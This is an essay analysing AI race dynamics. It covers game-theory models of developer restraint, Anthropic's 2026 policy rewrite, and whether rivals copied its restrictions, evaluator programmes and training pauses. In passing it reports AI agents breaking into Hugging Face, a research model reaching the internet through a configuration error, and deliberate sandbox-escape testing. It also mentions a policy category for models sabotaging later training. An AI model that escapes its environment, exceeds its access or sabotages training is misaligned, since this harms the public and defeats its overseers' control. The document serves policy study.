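Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of misjudging a rival with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI developer that overestimates a rival could make the same mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the theory, so it doesn't test whether the theory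 is right.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard won't use a risky technology if it is far less capable than the leader or only moderately hostile toward the leader. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will use it despite the danger, so the shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up.

They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. For example, a developer might withhold the full version of a model because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and release a weaker version with a 2% chance instead. If research cuts the full version's risk to 15%, the developer may decide to release it, which raises the public's risk from 2% to 15%.

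People in an experiment behaved somewhat like the hostile laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in a game risk far less than companies do, so the result only modestly supports the idea that companies trying to catch up will set the laxest thresholds.

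### A game of strict and lax thresholds

A simpler game shows what one developer's restraint achieves. Developers A and B each choose a strict threshold, under which they treat a model as dangerous unless they can rule out danger, or a lax one, under which they treat it as dangerous only once they have proof. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The numbers are invented and include only what the developers themselves care about.

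| Game | A lax, B strict | Both strict | Both lax | A strict, B lax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lax threshold is better for A whatever B does, because A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict and 1 instead of 0 if B is lax. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both were strict. If only A is strict, B stays lax and gets 4. A's restraint doesn't change B's threshold unless the two can make an agreement that holds.

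Because developers keep releasing models, they can have a reason to stay strict. Suppose A stays strict until B is lax, and is then lax for good. B can get a payoff of 3 every round by staying strict, or 4 once and 1 in every later round by turning lax. Staying strict is at least as good for B if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But this works only if A can tell when B has been lax, which is difficult when B is just demanding a little more proof of danger.

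The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In this game, A does best by matching B, so it should be strict if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be strict, and lax if it thinks the chance is lower. If A adopts a strict threshold first and B believes that A will keep it, B gets 3 by following and only 2 by staying lax, so one developer's restraint can make both strict.

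In deadlock, both developers prefer an unrestrained race to mutual restraint. If A alone holds back, B's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and B has no reason to follow. B would also refuse an agreement for both to hold back. B would adopt a strict threshold only if something changed the payoffs, such as a law, legal liability or pressure from customers. The public might still be far better off if both thresholds were strict, since the payoffs leave out harm to everyone else.

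The developers may also have different preferences. If A has the payoffs of the stag hunt and B those of deadlock, B will be lax, and A's best reply is to be lax too. So one rival that prefers to race can prevent restraint that A would have welcomed. In all three games, however, A's strict threshold could protect the public from some misusers who wouldn't switch to B's model, a benefit the payoffs don't include either.

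### When restraint is in a developer's interest

The danger partly determines which game developers are in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

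The firms can race by developing at top speed, or pace themselves by waiting for safety research. In the simplest case, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on two cut-offs.

| Rate of disaster (λ) | Stable behaviour | Similar game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Deadlock |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing or pacing | Stag hunt |
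| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing | None of the three, since a firm gains by slowing down alone |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.4, the firms race. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.75, the cut-offs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and at the same disaster rate the firms could either race or hold back. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth.

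Between the cut-offs, restraint benefits a firm only if its rival responds. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. The leader therefore races, but slowing down would lower its payoff by only 1.5%, which a firm that cared even a little about harm to the public might accept.

Secrecy can turn this middle case into something like a prisoner's dilemma. If a firm can hide its progress for long enough, it gains by racing in secret while its rival paces, even though both firms would rather pace together than both race. Danger thresholds have the same problem, because developers can rarely check how strictly a rival judges its unreleased models.

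Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much risk would fall if one of three competing labs slowed down alone. In his main scenario, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that best served the labs' joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down by less, and the risk falls by less than it would under the common rule. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from someone else's scenario. The comparison between one lab slowing down and all three doing so is more informative, but it also depends on how much the labs gain by finishing first.

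Other recent papers disagree about how bad competition has to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that loses the race without a disaster gets a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* plays much the same role as enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. If *W* is small, a country has little reason to risk disaster to win.

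It is hard to tell which game real developers are playing. B benefits from A's restraint in all three games. The games differ in whether B would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and whether it would keep to an agreement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. But that could be true in any of the three games. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of AI capabilities. If they meant it, their companies are probably not in deadlock with Anthropic. They could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company wants a joint slowdown but is tempted to cheat.

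### The unilateralist's curse

Standards can slip even if nobody is competing. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and would all withhold them if they recognised the danger. Each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging its model as safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse.

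The curse gives each developer a reason to be stricter than if it were the only one. To bring the overall chance of a release down to 20%, each of the five would have to cut its chance of misjudgement to about 4%. If only one developer improved, even to the point of never making a mistake, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one of the other four would release the model, so the overall chance would fall by only 8 percentage points.

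Pooling their judgements would help far more. If the developers followed a majority vote, they would release a dangerous model only if at least three of them misjudged it, which would lower the chance of release to about 6%. A developer can also learn from what the others do. Suppose it initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and every developer judges either kind correctly 80% of the time. If it judges the model safe but the other four judge it dangerous, the model has a more than 98% chance of being dangerous.

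Real developers' misjudgements, like their systems' failures, are probably correlated. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 20%, but a vote wouldn't reduce it. A competitor may also hold a model back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power, and then its decision isn't evidence of danger.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

The best evidence that competition affects these judgements comes from inside Anthropic. Until February 2026, its policy implied that the company would pause if it lacked the safeguards a threshold required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

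Karnofsky felt this incentive himself. The policy's higher thresholds, for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, were widely understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by making security so strict that it amounted to a pause. He described enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

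Karnofsky's account of the pressure supports the policy change he wanted, but it is more believable because it also reflects badly on his employer's ability to judge its own models. His assurance about the judgments themselves is weaker evidence, because he was involved in the process and outsiders can't see everything the company saw.

Pressure can also distort how a developer designates models as dangerous, even if each decision looks reasonable. Suppose that overlooking a dangerous model would harm the developer by 10 units and that treating a model as dangerous harms it by 1. It should then designate a model as dangerous whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. If the designation instead means a long pause that harms it by 6 units, the bar rises to 60%. The developer now requires something closer to proof, although the written threshold hasn't changed. Competition contributes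 because a pause is a bigger setback when rivals keep working.

Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern, because the ASL-3 safeguards it triggered were demanding but achievable. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons would have been weaker without something like the policy. A burdensome consequence can therefore motivate a company to build better safeguards, if it believes it can finish them.

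### Anthropic's new threshold for AI research

In the same rewrite, Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for dangerous ability in AI research with one. According to Williams and Freund, a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had already used that measure for the higher threshold, so in effect it removed the lower one.

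Anthropic had promised to produce an "affirmative case" when a model reached the lower threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It no longer promises this, and instead recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at the new threshold. Anthropic commits itself only to pursuing the relevant nonbinding goals in its published safety plan.

The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the lower threshold in the same month it reported that a threshold of this kind was becoming harder to rule out. It also gave competition as its main reason for the rewrite.

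This change has more innocent explanations. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, a year before it came out, and he had wider complaints about the old one, including that it set goals nobody could meet. An entry-level researcher's work is also an awkward measure, because a model might do most of it without speeding up AI progress much. These points explain why Anthropic might have wanted a better definition, but not why it stopped promising an affirmative case.

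Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. It gave no reason for the removals, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think such risks unlikely to be catastrophic. It added a category for sabotage, which covers a model that uses its access to sensitive systems to manipulate how later models are trained or deployed.

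### Thresholds that held

Competition has not always made thresholds laxer. Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 as dangerous, and OpenAI did the same with Astra, while both were competing for customers. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic also committed to keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Meta's April 2026 policy made its critical threshold easier to reach.

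Developers seem readier to admit that a model is dangerous when they can still sell it. In each of the cases above, the company could still release the model, or most of its abilities, once it had added safeguards. Meta's change is especially strong evidence because the same revision eased the consequences of crossing the threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its lower threshold for AI research under a policy that could have required it to pause.

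That pattern comes from only a few decisions at three companies, and the companies that publish detailed policies may be unusually careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that such measures work in the long term. Outsiders also learn far more about the models companies designate as dangerous than about the borderline models they clear, and Karnofsky's account suggests that the pressure is greatest in borderline cases.

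## Do other developers follow when one restricts a model?

A developer that restricts its model achieves much more if a rival then does the same. In the earlier example with A and B, one unrestricted model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 5 in 1,000, and restricting both models lowers it to 1 in 1,000. If B will release its model whatever A does, A's restriction doesn't lower the chance. But if A's example makes B 25 percentage points more likely to restrict its own model, A lowers the expected chance by 1 in 1,000.

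With more rivals, the effect of A's example depends largely on the kind of harm. Suppose A has four rivals and each independently has a 70% chance of following it. The chance that all four follow is only 24%, and a determined misuser needs just one that doesn't. For accidents and loss of control, each rival's model is a separate source of danger, so A's example helps even if some rivals ignore it.

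Since 2023 the leading developers have often taken similar precautions within months of each other. It is harder to show that one of them acted because of another.

### What would count as following

Developers could act alike for at least four reasons, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Reason | Expected pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation | A rival acts soon after the first developer and copies details that it could have chosen differently |
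| Similar models | Each developer acts when its own model nears a threshold, whoever went first |
| A shared incident | Several developers act soon after the incident, including some that had ignored earlier examples |
| Regulation or government pressure | Companies act near a deadline, and those beyond the government's reach don't |

When a second developer takes the same precaution as the first, this is much better evidence of imitation if the second was unlikely to take it independently. Suppose OpenAI is initially thought equally likely to follow Anthropic's example or to decide independently. If OpenAI takes a precaution that it would take 90% of the time as a follower and 80% of the time independently, the chance that it was following rises from 50% to only 53%. If it would take the precaution 30% of the time as a follower and 1% of the time independently, the chance rises to 97%.

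### How Anthropic's policy spread

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and they write that many of these companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Most of the companies chose capability thresholds linked to safeguards when they could have described their safety work in many other ways, which suggests a common source.

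That source may not have been Anthropic alone. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. Governments also pushed for it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. The deadline probably explains that timing better than Anthropic's example. But it was easier for governments to ask for such a document because a few companies had already written one.

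Some parts of Anthropic's policy spread more widely than others. The table gives METR's count for the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
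| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A third of the companies did not include a promise to halt development, which could hurt them more than any of the other promises. The counts also don't distinguish firm promises from vague ones. NVIDIA and Cohere put more weight on harms in particular fields, such as discrimination, than most of the others.

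The frameworks then became a foundation for law. Williams and Freund name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, whose Code of Practice fills in the details. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the Code must define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached.

This may be the widest effect that any one developer's safety policy has had, since a law also binds companies that would never have followed voluntarily. But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company can comply with a lax framework. The practice that spread between companies was publishing a policy, which doesn't show that rivals will restrict a model when Anthropic does.

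### Designations in biology

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, as having High capability in biology. By November, Google DeepMind had also strengthened its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that none of the three companies could rule out that its new models would help someone make a biological weapon. All three reported tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

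The short interval suggests imitation, but the companies' models were also reaching similar abilities at the same time. In April 2025, a month before Anthropic's decision, OpenAI had defined its High threshold as meaningful help for people with a basic technical background, which is close to Anthropic's definition. METR also quotes OpenAI's finding that, without safeguards, models like deep research, a ChatGPT tool from February 2025, were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help. So even before Anthropic's decision, OpenAI expected to reach its threshold soon.

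This match was predictable, like the one that raised the chance of imitation only to 53%. Anthropic may still have influenced how strictly OpenAI judged an uncertain case, because it had shown that a company could designate a model as dangerous and keep selling it. That would have made the same choice less alarming for a competitor.

Bengio and colleagues name only those three developers. Meta's policy at the time still had its "uniquely enable" test, and xAI's thresholds bound it only loosely. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

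The clearest evidence that some rivals did not follow comes from CAISI's tests, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more freely than the American models did. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 more than a year after Anthropic's decision. Its weights are open, so three careful American companies can't prevent someone with harmful aims from trying it. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 but eventually released those weights too.

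### Restrictions on cyber models

In cybersecurity, restrictions spread between developers more clearly than formal designations did. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical in September. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to match either decision.

Yet Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skills, five months before OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking skills. Both companies ended up giving the public a version that blocks dangerous cyber requests and giving vetted users more access. Google also launched Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at the end of September. According to METR, the policies of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI cover cyberattacks, so those companies have a formal category they could place a model in.

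Copying Anthropic doesn't fully explain why OpenAI restricted Astra, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. By the time it restricted Astra, OpenAI had a more capable model, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Those were sufficient reasons for caution, whatever Anthropic had done. Still, Anthropic's vetted access gave OpenAI a working example of how to restrict a model and keep some customers.

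### We Must Pace the Frontier

The most direct test of whether rivals follow began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

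Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He was asking companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
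2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step doesn't have to slow a company down, so it is the easiest of the three for a competitor to match.

Sam Altman said the same day that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the best evidence of imitation so far, because OpenAI is unlikely to have announced the same measure in the same words on the same day by coincidence. The wider desire to slow down was probably not imitation, because Altman also said it had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent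 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Others supported the call but promised less. Elon Musk endorsed it, though he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, but he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can therefore hold back a model without accepting a competitor's argument for a general slowdown.

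Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece scornful of Amodei's later proposals, Brivael Le Pogam, founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that rules for the leading laboratories would let them write the rules and shut others out. Rivals have little reason to copy restraint if they see it as a way to keep them behind.

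### What became of the promise

Within a week of the essay, more than 100 researchers and others had set out what credible evaluation would require. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators with editorial control and no other significant business with the company. It also asked for several evaluation organisations at each company and openness about the terms of their access.

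Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the terms. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four projects.

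| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture in other roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scale | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; a six-week Transluce project |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Resources that OpenAI selects for each project |
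| Staff | May share almost anything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can ask for redactions in set categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI followed Anthropic within about a month but gave its evaluators less access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators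 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work, which would be less independent than the open letter demanded. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

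By November OpenAI had another reason to go ahead. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its programme to the accord, and Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. Anthropic's example best explains why OpenAI made the promise so quickly, but the accord may have done as much as that example to make OpenAI carry out a version of the promise.

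### Why a rival might copy a good example

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way a safety practice could spread without a law or agreement. When new recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and he calls the result a "race to the top".

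The mechanism is plausible because the leading companies compete for a small number of researchers. But Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that applicants may name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about the practice's importance.

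Mowshowitz also makes the deeper objection that Anthropic's lead encourages its rivals to build more capable models as well as to adopt better safeguards. Amodei accepts that a company sets a more powerful example when it is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. If the safeguards at the "top" are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade. A developer that restricts a model to set an example should therefore consider how much it sped up the field to reach a position where others would notice.

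Employees can also fail to change a company's behavior. OpenAI fired three safety employees, who then said they feared the company was retreating from its promise to give evaluators employee-like access. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

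### Pauses and releases in late 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice after the Hugging Face incident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August, when the company also moved resources into safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During this pause, it had AI agents try to break out of their test environments so it could fix the flaws they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

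Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and argued that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The timing of these pauses fits a response to a shared incident much better than it fits one company imitating the other, since both had seen their own models misbehave.

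Anthropic's next pause is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models. It would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve future ones. During the delay it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, though smaller research projects continued.

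Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. Even on his optimistic assumption that dangerous systems are six model generations away, six waits would add only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days each time, so Anthropic is waiting on its own for only about a sixth to a quarter of the time it thinks every developer should wait.

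Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when to resume. The blogger believes the delay is real, since Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival that can't verify a pause has less reason to match it. Amodei's evaluators could help if they had the access to confirm such dates.

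Rivals kept releasing models throughout this period. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

Google supported a slower pace in September, but these dates show that it still released models rapidly. They don't show that anyone took advantage of a competitor's pause, because companies prepare releases well in advance. All four of Google's models also came out before Amodei's announcement on 30 November, although the prospectus had disclosed the delay on 26 October.

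OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. The speed again suggests that OpenAI pays close attention to what Anthropic announces. But this was at most a partial match, because proposing limits on future systems requires a company to give up much less than delaying its next model does.

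### Did holding back hurt the companies?

Anthropic expected its restraint to put it at a disadvantage. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and also mentioned lost revenue. In October, Amodei had written that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June.

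Investors did not treat the November delay as a disaster. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. Its shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price the following week, then rose about 8% to nearly $99 in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

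A share price is also a poor measure of lost customers. Delaying the training of a future model can't reduce sales of today's models. If the delay hurts Anthropic, the harm will probably come in 2027, when a competitor's next model may come out before its own. The case is therefore not yet evidence for or against the perverse-effect argument, which predicts that careful developers will lose their position. OpenAI made a more immediate commercial sacrifice, because it shelved a model it had planned to sell in October.

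### Weaker commitments can spread too

Developers may copy lax policies as well as strict ones. Anthropic broadened its marginal-risk clause in October 2024. By April 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had each published a policy that took other developers' conduct or models into account, at least implicitly. If the biology designations of 2025 are evidence that precautions spread, these policies are also evidence that exceptions spread.

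The causes are uncertain here too. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025 because of the Seoul deadline, and all five companies faced the same competitors. Companies can also reverse a weakening, as Google did when it later removed the sentence that made its whole framework depend on other developers.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a second case. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises, particularly promises to pause, without adding the new reports and safety goals that Anthropic offered in return. Six weeks later, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as its measure for critical models. That is close to what they feared, but Meta may have drafted the change earlier, and the same revision made other parts of its policy stricter. By contrast, OpenAI committed in a new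 policy in May not to deploy a model whose remaining risk was above an acceptable level.

In the rewrite, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it could match them at a similar cost. For the most demanding safeguards, however, it now starts from a lower level and will go further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A policy like this can spread a precaution that another developer has already taken. But if every leading developer adopted it and none had a clear lead, each would be waiting for another to go first.

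## Should a developer promise to stop if its rivals do not?

If each developer's promises depend on the others', one of them has to commit first. Many people believed that Anthropic had done so in 2023, when it published a policy implying that it would stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics agreed that the promise had been unworkable. They objected mainly to how the company had used it and how little it now promised instead.

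### The old promise

Anthropic made the promise indirectly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Anthropic could revise the old policy that contained its promise, and an escape clause let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, who assessed the new policy for the Centre for the Governance of AI, conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

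Anthropic's employees often made the company's commitments sound firmer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Some told him that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

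### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help an amateur make a known chemical or biological weapon, the two are almost the same, because Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet the standard it recommends to the industry.

Models that could automate AI research are where Anthropic expects some of the greatest dangers, and where its own promises differ most from what it recommends for all developers. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. On its own, it promises security research, thorough logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour, but no particular level of safety.

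The company also committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists its safety goals, which the company can change. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models and explain why the company is going ahead with them.

Anthropic wrote special rules for the argument that rivals will release it anyway. They apply if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little. It must then publish four things:

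1. What it knows about competitors' models and safeguards.
2. How that comparison affected its assessment.
3. What benefits it expects from continuing.
4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report alone. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

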